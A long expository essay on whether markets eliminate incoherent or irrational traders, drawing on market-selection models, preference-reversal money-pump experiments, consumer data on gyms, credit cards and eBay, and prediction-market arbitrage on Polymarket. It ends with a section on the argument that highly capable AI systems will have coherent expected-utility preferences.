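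With standard preferences and the same risk aversion, the first of these results would be reversed because the optimist would save less. Expecting to be rich, he would spend an extra 6 per cent of his wealth each year. His wealth would then grow 4 percentage points a year more slowly than the accurate agent's, and his share of total wealth would fall towards zero. QuantEcon's lecture shows that, in general, both agents can survive only if risk aversion exceeds the number that measures their reluctance to vary consumption over time. Borovička points out that economists often choose values in this range to match the behaviour of asset prices. That makes survival plausible, but it doesn't establish that actual investors have these preferences.

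### Coherent losers and incoherent survivors

The mistaken trader in the coin example assigns probability 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, so his beliefs are coherent and nobody can make a Dutch book against him. He loses his wealth because his beliefs are false.

A trader whose degrees of belief are 0.75 for heads and 0.5 for tails violates the probability axioms, and a monopolist could charge her up to 1.25 for a pair of tickets that will pay only 1. In the market, though, the pair costs 1. With logarithmic utility, she divides her bets in proportion to her degrees of belief, putting 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails. If she replaces the accurate trader and saves as much as the mistaken trader, she takes his wealth at exactly the rate the accurate trader did, because only the ratio of her degrees of belief affects her bets, and that ratio is right.

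A person may also survive by refusing to bet. Some people prefer known odds to unknown ones. They consider several probabilities possible and judge each investment by the worst of them. Blume and Easley report a result by Scott Condie that such traders can survive among accurate ones if the economy as a whole faces no risk, because they can hold safe portfolios and stay out of the betting. If the economy faces risk and the truth lies well inside the range they consider, they die out. *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdijkova and Sciubba, 2012) studies a related preference and finds that people who dislike unknown odds survive, but have no long-run effect on prices, if the economy as a whole faces no risk or if the uncertainty about the odds fades with time. In both cases these people are fully insured against that uncertainty, so they behave as if they maximised expected utility with correct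 beliefs.

Traders with incoherent preferences can survive too. In one example, two traders have accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, and live indefinitely. One is time-consistent, with a discount factor of 0.95, and saves 95 per cent of her wealth each period. The other is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, who applies a discount factor of 0.98 per period and also halves the weight of all future periods relative to the present. Each period he plans to save more from the next one onwards, then changes his mind when it arrives. He still saves 96.1 per cent of his wealth each period, so after about 400 periods the consistent trader has 1 per cent of their combined wealth.

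A consistent trader with a discount factor of 0.98 would save 98 per cent and drive him out in turn. But she would also drive out a consistent trader with a discount factor of 0.961, who saves exactly as much as he does.

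## Controlled experiments on markets and irrational traders

Markets might remove incoherence without bankrupting anyone if people who lose money from it change their behaviour. Most models of market selection leave this out because they fix each trader's preferences and let the losses accumulate. Experimenters have tested this possibility by deliberately exploiting people and observing how they respond.

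### Money pumps in the laboratory

The usual target is preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she turned down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported it in 1971. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes a typical pair of gambles:

- The P bet offers 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
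- The $ bet offers 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

The P bet and the $ bet are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the P bet, which they will almost certainly win, but ask a higher price for the $ bet. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter asks for the lowest price a person would accept, draws an offer at random, and buys the bet for the offered amount if it is at least that price. Overstating the price gains the person nothing and risks losing an offer she would have accepted.

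The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, partly by paying people according to their answers. When paid participants chose the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher 70 per cent of the time.

Such answers make a money pump possible. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for $5, swaps it for the P bet, which she says she prefers, and buys the P bet back for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

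Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran this pump on people who had started with $7. Each person chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that he planned to exploit them. He went round the cycle once for every pair on which they had reversed, and then everybody repeated the tasks. Braga gives the results alongside those for people who did the same tasks without the pump:

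| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Each reversal cost the participant the gap between the two prices. Multiplying the averages gives a loss of roughly $8 per person in the first run, more than the starting stake, and $3 in the second. Reversals fell by a third in the group that faced the pump and by a ninth in the other group. People seem to have learned something from being exploited, but they still reversed on more than one pair in four, about as often as people who had never lost money this way.

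Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, taught the lesson more forcefully. Their 83 participants saw one pair at a time and knew they would have to make any trade their answers implied. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenter ran the money pump and asked about the same pair again, until the person answered consistently. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Of those 29, five reversed on the second pair and none on the third. By the third pair, 40 people had experienced the pump at least once, and one of them reversed on it. Six of the other 43 did, even though they had answered consistently until then.

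It is less clear that anybody's preferences became coherent. Participants in this experiment never played the bets, so, as Braga points out, it didn't matter which one they preferred. A participant who gave both bets the same price would have been safe whatever she thought of them. Participants also couldn't refuse a trade, so they could only stop losing money by changing their answers.

People outside the laboratory can refuse to trade. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, observe that people rarely meet such an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick. They suspect that people protect themselves from these tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent.

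### Whether the lesson carries over

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who had faced arbitrage in one setting also reversed their preferences less often in a second setting without it. This was true even when the second set of choices was hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The result is evidence against the idea that people learn only to please an experimenter who can take their money. They became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the $ bet.

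There is some reason to think this corrects a real mistake. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They looked at 620 reversals in which the sum lay between the person's two prices. In about two-thirds of these, the only inconsistency was that the person had priced the $ bet above the sum but chose the sum over the bet. Only a tenth involved cyclical choices, like the academic's preferences over his three contracts. The psychologists' explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and make too little allowance for the small chance of winning it. If so, a lower price for the $ bet is closer to what they would really accept.

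But the lesson may also make people more cautious about long shots in general. According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry and Shogren found in a follow-up experiment published in 2007 that people who had learned about money pumps also put lower values on other gambles with a small chance of winning, even though nobody had caught them being inconsistent about those gambles.

In the follow-up, people also learned from hypothetical examples of money pumps, without losing any money. People therefore don't need to be exploited to learn this kind of lesson, since someone can just explain the problem to them. But a firm that profits from the mistake has no reason to explain it, as in the hidden-fee model.

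These experiments are also a poor model of a competitive market, because the experimenter knew everybody's prices and had no rivals. With competing dealers, each bet would have had a single price, so the woman in the example would have had no losses to learn from.

### Repeated markets without a money pump

A market without arbitrage can still punish mistakes, though less reliably. Suppose a gamble is worth £3 to a buyer and she bids £4 in an auction where the bids set a common price. If the price is £5, she doesn't buy. If it is £2, she still gets a bargain. She loses money only if the price falls between £3 and £4. Loomes and colleagues therefore expect experience to correct the mistakes of traders whose bids are close to the market price, but to leave many other mistakes uncorrected.

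In 1996 James Cox and Grether had groups of five people sell the bets in repeated auctions. In one type of auction, the person who asked the least sold the bet at the second-lowest price. When real money was at stake, the share of people choosing the P bet who priced the $ bet higher fell from 75 per cent at first to 28 per cent by the fifth auction. But among people who chose the $ bet, the share who priced the P bet higher rose from 8 to 33 per cent.

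Braga doubts that these people had discovered what the bets were worth to them. Their prices moved towards the previous market price, which was always near the bottom of the range. This lowered the price of the $ bet most, because people disagreed about it most. Fewer of the usual reversals would follow even if nobody had learned anything about gambles.

Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by using the middle bid or asking price as the market price. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and ran each auction six times. The $ bet offered a 19 per cent chance of £18, and the P bet an 81 per cent chance of £4. At the end, everybody chose between the two bets.

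| | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling auctions, first round | 49 | 10 |
| Selling auctions, sixth round | 42 | 19 |
| Buying auctions, first round | 39 | 10 |
| Buying auctions, sixth round | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. At first, the same people also asked much more to sell a gamble than they would pay to buy it, but by the sixth round the difference in market prices was no longer statistically significant. So it seems unsafe to infer that a market that removes one error will remove others.

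Some economists think reversals are mostly careless mistakes by people with coherent preferences. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier data and found that choices and prices agree better when people have a financial reason to answer truthfully. Under those incentives, a model with stable preferences and random errors fits the data as well as any model could. The 42 reversals against 19 in the last round of selling look too lopsided to be carelessness, though Braga warns that random errors can produce patterns that look systematic.

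### Markets with random bidders

A market might also look rational even if nobody in it learns. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that shoppers who choose at random will still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. Suppose each of a thousand shoppers has $12 and spends a random part of it on apples. They buy an average of about six apples each when the price is $1, and about three when it is $2. Some shoppers will buy more after the price rises, but total sales will fall, as textbook theory predicts. An economist who sees only total sales therefore can't infer that the shoppers are rational.

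Gode and Sunder (1993) took this idea further by replacing human traders with "zero-intelligence" computer programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade takes place as soon as two prices meet. The only restriction was what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint: no buyer could pay more than a unit was worth to it, and no seller could accept less than the unit's cost. The programs achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can produce "aggregate rationality not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

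The restriction helps, for example, when two programs bid for a unit that cost its seller 2. The unit is worth 10 to the first program, which bids at random between 0 and 10, and 6 to the second, which bids at random between 0 and 6. The first has a 70% chance of bidding higher. If the second wins, the trade still creates a gain of 4, instead of 8. If both could bid anything up to 20, each would be equally likely to win, and the second might pay 15 for a unit worth 6 to it.

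Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that this restriction isn't a budget constraint. A budget limits how much a buyer can spend, so a buyer with 10 can still bid 8 for something worth 6 to her. No market could stop her, because the organisers don't know what it is worth to her. A trader who never makes such a bid shows a basic form of rationality, so Gode and Sunder had put into their programs some of the rationality they attributed to the market. When they removed the restriction, the market was no longer efficient.

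Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converged to equilibrium. They ran the simulation for 150 trading periods and measured how much prices varied within each. The median standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with human traders. With programs that used past bids to estimate which offers would succeed, and chose the most profitable, it was 1.74. The random traders captured most of the available gains without reaching a stable price, so luck largely determined who got those gains.

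The criticism seems right, and it limits what the result shows about incoherent agents. A program that obeys the restriction never loses on a trade, so nobody could pump money from it. Gode and Sunder showed that a market can function without clever traders, but not that it can function when traders misjudge what things are worth to them.

Experiments with people still support their emphasis on market rules. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle, and they missed many of the gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith had traders announce their prices publicly in a double auction, and prices soon approached equilibrium. Sunder now takes a more qualified view, writing in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that traders' intelligence has little effect on some market outcomes but matters for others.

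### Shipping charges on eBay

Becker's argument also requires that shoppers' mistakes cancel out. They may not cancel out if a seller encourages everybody to make the same mistake, for example by splitting a price into two parts. Hossain and Morgan tested this in 80 eBay auctions by randomly varying the shipping charge.

According to Laibson's lecture notes, the seller received $7.54 when shipping was free and a total of $10.14 when shipping cost $3.99. The winning bid fell by only $1.39, to $6.15, whereas bidders who took full account of the charge would have lowered their bids by $3.99. The seller therefore received $2.60 more by charging for shipping.

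Brown, Hossain and Morgan then sold iPods in 76 auctions to test whether disclosing the shipping charge would help bidders account for it. The charge appeared at the top of the auction page in some auctions and only at checkout in others. Laibson reports that an extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by $1.13 when the charge was hidden and by $0.66 when it was disclosed. Revenue would have risen by $1.00 if bidders had ignored the hidden charge, and with so few auctions, the other 13 cents may be chance. Disclosure reduced the error, but even bidders who could see the charge took only about a third of it into account.

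By the same estimates, disclosing the shipping charge added $6.99 to revenue, less 47 cents for every dollar of shipping, so it raised revenue only when the charge was below about $15. If the estimates are roughly right, sellers will disclose small charges and hide large ones.

Careful bidders can do little to protect careless ones in an auction. Suppose ten people each value an item at $10 and shipping costs $4. Eight of them notice the charge and bid $6, while two overlook it and bid $10. One of those two wins, and since the winner on eBay pays roughly the second-highest bid, she pays $14 in total for something she values at $10. In Schwartz's market for clothes dryers, a shop that offered a bad deal lost its careful customers, but an auction seller needs only two careless bidders to get the higher price.

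Neither experiment can show the long-run effects of competition among sellers. Each changed the charges in a small number of auctions and measured the seller's revenue, but not other sellers' responses. Competition might eventually return the extra revenue to buyers through lower winning bids, as in the safety-in-markets argument, but a seller who switched to free shipping would still give up $2.60 an item.

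### Stakes, participants and time

Most of the laboratory experiments gave participants little reason to be careful. Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in one study of preference reversal cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision, because the experimenter would play only one of every eighteen decisions for money. Even on the decision that was played, the loss was about 12 cents. Braga replies that these figures may be far too low, since nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a participant. He adds that if people don't realise they are making a mistake, the size of the loss hardly matters.

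Larger sums can make a difference. In 1994 Peter Bohm offered people a choice between 1,000 Swedish kronor (about $200) in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and also asked how much they would bid for each. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62 and 81 per cent of those who chose the earlier payment bid more for the later one. In a group of 32 finance students bidding for real payments, only 15 per cent did, and the opposite reversal was about as common. These students knew more about finance than most people, so the result may not hold for less knowledgeable borrowers.

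It is also hard to tell whether markets teach people or attract those who already make fewer mistakes. Among people who trade sports cards, for example, those with the most experience show the smallest gap between buying and selling prices, but people with larger gaps may have lost interest or money and left. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, addressed this problem with an experiment on more than 380 children and teenagers. They gave some of the subjects market experience and then tested whether the subjects' choices were consistent. Not everyone complied with the plan, so the researchers could only estimate bounds on the effect.

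No experiment of this kind lasts long enough to show whether irrational traders go broke. Loomes and colleagues' sessions took about an hour, and the average participant left with £7.06. At the rate of loss in the second run of the 1985 experiment, a person would need about 10,000 runs to lose $30,000 in savings. An eBay customer who overlooked the same shipping charge once a week would lose about $135 a year, which is probably too little to ruin her, and she might not learn from the loss if she never compared the totals.

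## Evidence from real markets

A supermarket's records can follow the same shoppers for years, which no laboratory session can do.

### What a money pump could take from shoppers

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures a shopper's incoherence by the share of her spending that a money pump could take. Suppose coffee costs $3 a packet and cereal $2 a box in January, and a shopper buys six packets and four boxes. In February the prices swap, and she buys four packets and six boxes.

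| | Cost at January prices | Cost at February prices |
|---|---|---|
| January basket (6 coffee, 4 cereal) | $26 | $24 |
| February basket (4 coffee, 6 cereal) | $24 | $26 |

Each month she paid $26 for one basket when she could have had the other for $24. If she prefers more food to less, no stable utility function explains both choices. An exploiter could buy the January basket at February prices and sell it to her at January prices, then do the reverse with the February basket, making $2 each time. The index is his total profit divided by her total spending, which here is 4/52, or 7.7 per cent.

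In general, suppose she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, and she could have afforded either basket both times. If p·x is the cost of x at prices p, the index is

[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′).

Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week baskets. Of these households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once, but mostly by small amounts. The index was typically about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 on the average monthly bill of $213.

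An exploiter could have taken this amount, but nobody did. The stores charged these households the same prices as everyone else. To run the money pump, an exploiter would have needed to know a household's shopping lists and the stores' prices in advance, and to buy the January basket at February prices before January. Echenique and colleagues call this exploiter "a fictional character" and take no position on whether exploiters drive inconsistent shoppers out of markets.

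Finding a contradiction would have been the easy part of exploiting these households. An exploiter needs only one per household, and comparing baskets two at a time reveals one in 395 of the 396 households. Finding them all would be harder, because a contradiction can run through a long chain of purchases and 26 baskets allow more than 10²⁵ chains. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show, in a comment on the article, that calculating a household's average or median index is computationally hard for large datasets.

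It is less certain that the households' preferences were incoherent. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons paid less. When the researchers allowed for price errors of the size that coupons cause, none of the contradictions was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. They admit that their test rejects too rarely, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected rationality for only about 5 per cent of the contradictions.

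They also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, and only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. So a shopper can pass this test without having any preferences, much as Becker's random shoppers bought fewer apples when the price rose. The index was higher for older, poorer and less educated households, which may have made more mistakes or may only have used more coupons.

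### Gyms and credit cards

The grocery stores did not charge inconsistent shoppers more, but a firm that sells contracts can profit from customers who misjudge their own behaviour. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of over $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. On average, they could have saved $600 over their membership.

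Some members may have chosen the flat fee to encourage themselves to exercise, but that does not explain when they cancelled. Members on monthly contracts paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about both how often they would exercise and how promptly they would cancel.

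Experience does not seem to help much. Heidhues and colleagues describe a study by Nardotto in which it did little to improve the choices of people with overly expensive gym contracts. These people were too optimistic about both their past and future attendance, and someone who misremembers how often she went can't work out what each visit cost.

Members really paid the $600, unlike the $12.80 of groceries. But they received access to a gym in return, so it is not a Dutch book. Nor is the $600 a measure of the clubs' profit from overconfidence, since competition may already have lowered the monthly fee for everyone.

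Credit-card companies seem to look for customers who will make such mistakes. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar studied credit-card offers mailed to American households. According to Laibson's summary, issuers offered less educated customers lower introductory interest rates but much higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Like the loan with a decoy, these offers look cheap to borrowers who expect to behave better than they will.

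When states increased unemployment insurance, customers were less exposed to a sudden loss of income, and issuers relied more heavily on late and hidden fees. This suggests that issuers hold back on these fees when they fear that customers will default, since a late fee is worth little to an issuer if the customer cannot pay it. Customers' tastes alone therefore cannot easily explain the change.

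Schwartz's careful shoppers cannot protect careless ones from a bank that sends the two groups different offers. But Ru and Schoar studied the offers and did not measure what people eventually paid. Some households may also have good reasons to want a low introductory rate.

The US CARD Act of 2009 restricted several of these fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards, which the Act covered, with small-business cards, which it did not. They estimated that the limits on fees reduced annual borrowing costs by 1.6 per cent of the average balance, and by more than 5.3 per cent for people with credit scores below 660. They put the total saving at $11.9 billion a year.

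Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that banks raised interest rates or lent less after they lost the fees. If competition had been returning the fees to customers through cheaper credit, rates should have risen, so this finding is a problem for the safety-in-markets argument. It fits Heidhues and colleagues' model, in which banks cannot profitably lower the up-front price further, so a cap on fees reduces their profits. But the comparison covers only a few years, and banks may have adjusted later or in other ways.

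The Act also required banks to tell customers how much interest they would save by paying off their balance in three years. Slightly more people then made the suggested payment, but total repayments did not measurably change. Schwartz hoped that regulators would try disclosure before restricting contract terms. Under the Act, the restrictions saved borrowers far more than the disclosure did.

### How many buyers read the contract

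*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tested whether enough buyers read contracts to discipline sellers. The study tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

Suppose a shop makes $200 on each clothes dryer. To deter it from adding a bad clause that saves it $10 per dryer, 5 per cent of customers would have to leave over the clause. If only 0.2 per cent leave, the shop gains from any bad clause that saves it more than about 40 cents per dryer. An informed minority then does almost nothing to keep bad terms out of contracts, even if plenty of people compare prices.

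Many consumers misunderstand even contracts that matter more to them than a software licence, though they may read these more carefully. Heidhues and colleagues cite a survey in which 68 per cent of consumers wrongly believed that homeowner's insurance covers cars, boats and motorcycles stolen from the property. They also cite a British report that found most consumers did not understand key features of mortgages. The fact that few buyers read the terms does not prove that most terms are harsh, because sellers may still fear complaints or bad reviews.

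### Palm and 3Com

Mispricing in a financial market ought to be easier to correct than bad contracts, because a trader who spots a wrong price can profit from it without educating anybody. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm, its hand-held computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.5 Palm shares.

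At the end of Palm's first day of trading, its shares cost $95.06 and 3Com's cost $81.81. Since 1.5 Palm shares cost about $143, these prices implied that the rest of 3Com, including a good deal of cash, was worth about minus $61 per 3Com share. Someone who wanted to own Palm could have bought 3Com instead, paying the equivalent of $55 for each Palm share and getting the rest of 3Com for nothing.

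An arbitrageur would have bought 3Com and sold Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them and buying them back later. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler, in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), explain why such trades did not close the gap. Palm shares were expensive to borrow, when traders could borrow them at all. Palm option prices implied that selling short cost enough to use up the profit.

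The theory of limited arbitrage fits this case well. The mispricing was public and easy to calculate, yet it lasted for weeks. People who bought Palm at $95 overpaid relative to the price of 3Com, but most of the excess went to whoever sold them the shares, and little went to arbitrageurs.

### Related contracts on Polymarket

Polymarket is a large online prediction market. A YES token on an event pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO token pays $1 if it doesn't. In an election with three candidates, each candidate has a separate contract. Exactly one will win, so a set of three YES tokens pays $1 in total and a set of three NO tokens pays $2. If the YES set costs $0.96 or the NO set costs $1.95, a trader can buy it for a guaranteed profit.

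Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for such profits in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They treated an account's purchases as one arbitrage if they came within an hour of each other and guaranteed a profit. By this method, traders made $39.6 million:

- $10.6 million came from YES and NO tokens on the same contract.
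- $29.0 million came from contracts on different outcomes of the same event.
- Less than $0.1 million came from separate but logically related markets, such as the winner of the US presidential election and the margin of victory.

Ten accounts made about $8.2 million of the total. The most profitable made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions. Saguillo and colleagues thought the number of trades by the largest accounts suggested bots.

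This method can mistake a successful bet for arbitrage. Suppose a trader buys a YES token for $0.40. News that makes YES more likely then raises its price to $0.60, and he buys a NO token for $0.40. He has paid $0.80 for two tokens that will together pay $1, but the prices of YES and NO added up to $1 at both moments. He made money because he was right about the news, or lucky.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used a much stricter method in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*. They excluded arbitrage between YES and NO tokens on the same contract, because Polymarket matches orders for both in one order book. In a week of data from May 2026, the two sets of prices mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated errors in the data feed. For sets of related contracts, they counted a profit only if the trader completed the set within ten minutes, or bought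 NO tokens and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds.

For the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the stricter method gives $291,424, about a hundredth of their $29.0 million estimate. Over all the years for which Gebele and colleagues had data, it gives $1.12 million. They left out one burst of 75 conversions that earned $381,748 in seven minutes, because the trades looked coordinated. The stricter method probably misses some slower arbitrage, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates. Either estimate is small compared with the more than $24 billion that traders spent on tokens on the exchange between late 2022 and March 2026.

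### How quickly the gaps closed

The conversion tool lets a trader turn NO tokens into cash before the event is over, so a full set of three becomes $2 immediately. Polymarket has no such tool for YES tokens, so a trader who buys a cheap set of YES tokens has to wait until the event is settled. In hours sampled from April and May 2026, nearly all the gaps that Gebele and colleagues found were in the prices of YES tokens.

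They measured how long 624 gaps lasted. Of these, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes, and half of the rest closed within about 16 seconds. Only five of the gaps with exact timings were in NO tokens. Their median duration was eight seconds, but five cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

Fast traders seem to compete for gaps they can close at once. The median profit from a conversion was about $1 until July 2024 and had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026. Gaps last when closing them would tie up a trader's money. If a set of YES tokens costs $0.98 and pays $1 in a year, the trader earns about 2 per cent, and he may earn more elsewhere. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that such delays explain much of the apparent mispricing of contracts that are far from settling. A contract can sell for less than $1 even if nobody doubts that it will pay out.

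Price gaps between exchanges are even harder to close, because a trader cannot cancel a token on one exchange against a token on another. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6 per cent of the events were listed on more than one platform at the same time, and the prices of equivalent contracts differed by 2 to 4 per cent on average.

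A trader also has to check that two contracts are equivalent. Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi both offer bets on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Someone who bought YES on one exchange and NO on the other could lose both bets.

Basketball offers a simpler test, because the contracts settle within hours. If a team wins by at least two points, it also wins the game, so a bet on the first outcome should never cost more than a bet on the second. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) checked prices like these every few seconds for 173 professional games. They found 290 gaps between related contracts, mostly near the end of games, and half lasted no more than 16 seconds. They found only seven gaps between the two sides of a single contract, with a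 median duration of 3.6 seconds. They could have missed shorter gaps, because each round of prices took at least 3.6 seconds to collect.

Most price gaps between related contracts offered little profit. The median return was about 1 per cent, and in three-quarters of cases a trader could buy an average of only 14.8 tokens of each kind at the quoted prices. A trade of that size would earn about 15 cents.

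### Who lost the money

The studies of arbitrage do not identify the losers, and the losers need not have been incoherent. Suppose three fans each buy a YES token on a different candidate, for $0.45, $0.40 and $0.25, from the same arbitrageur. He collects $1.10 and pays $1 to whichever fan wins, so the fans as a group are certain to lose $0.10. But any one of them could have won, so none faced a certain loss individually, and each may have coherent beliefs.

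Total profits and losses on Polymarket are easier to trace. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades and found that the top 1 per cent of profitable users made 76.5 per cent of the profits. Successful traders tended to post prices and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept the prices on offer. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) reports that about 40 per cent of users made a profit. These figures include every kind of trade, so most of the losses probably did not come from inconsistent prices.

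Some traders may lose money by overpaying for longshots, which are bets on unlikely events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that people who bought tokens for less than 10 cents and held them until settlement lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when every contract counted equally, but it became a gain of 4.1 cents when related contracts were grouped by event and every event counted equally.

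Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that people who keep buying longshots did not do especially badly and that experienced traders did not avoid the mistake, contrary to what market selection would lead one to expect. The tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made about a quarter of the next month's purchases, but lost about as much per dollar as other buyers. Longshots also lost money for traders at every level of experience. In any case, someone who pays 8 cents for a 6 per cent chance may have coherent but inaccurate beliefs, or may simply enjoy the gamble.

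### Why rare Dutch books are weak evidence of coherence

In the grocery data, 396 households made inconsistent choices and 98 did not, but nobody could have run a money pump on either group by selling them groceries at posted prices. An economist who looked only for Dutch books therefore could not have told the groups apart. This is a problem for version (b) of the market argument, which is that incoherent preferences must be rare because self-impoverishing trades are rare.

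Running a money pump on these households would also have earned little for the effort. An exploiter would have had to predict what a household wanted, then buy, store and deliver $213 worth of food a month to earn $12.80. A health club could collect far more from an overconfident member by offering a monthly contract that she forgets to cancel, and a count of Dutch books would not include those payments.

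Version (b) would be more convincing in a market where sellers can study each customer and tailor offers at little cost. Card issuers come close to this, and the offers they sent to less educated households suggest they found many mistakes worth exploiting.

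## Can the coherence of highly capable agents be assumed?

Some AI safety researchers expect highly capable AI systems to have coherent preferences, because incoherent ones would lead to losses. The argument does not require the losses to bankrupt the system, since its developers, or the system itself, could notice them and correct the fault. Coherence is a demanding standard here, because it requires the system to act as if it maximised expected utility.

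The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, developed it in two Arbital essays, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The philosopher Bales sets out three premises behind the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and rejects all of them.

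### The argument and its premises

A bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, because ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3. Expected utility works in the same way, but it replaces the money with numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

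- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

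The argument then runs as follows:

1. For any agent that violates one of the axioms, there is a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it worse off for certain.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps people to predict what they will do.

The third step follows from the first two by a theorem. Bales disputes the other three.

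### Whether avoiding losses requires expected utility

Yudkowsky illustrates the case for independence with a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to tossing a coin and getting nothing on heads or the first choice on tails.

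Suppose a switch determines what such a person will get if the coin lands tails, and it is set to the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. The coin lands tails, so she now faces the original choice and pays another penny to move the switch back. She would have done better to leave it alone, whichever way the coin landed. (If she foresees that she will move it back, she can refuse to pay the first penny.)

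According to Bales, Gustafsson's book provides arguments of this general kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has one for continuity. Suppose a system is so averse to some outcome that it would pay a penny to remove a chance of it, whether that chance were 10 per cent or one in a billion. This violates continuity, but the system gets something it prefers for each penny, so it does not face a sure loss.

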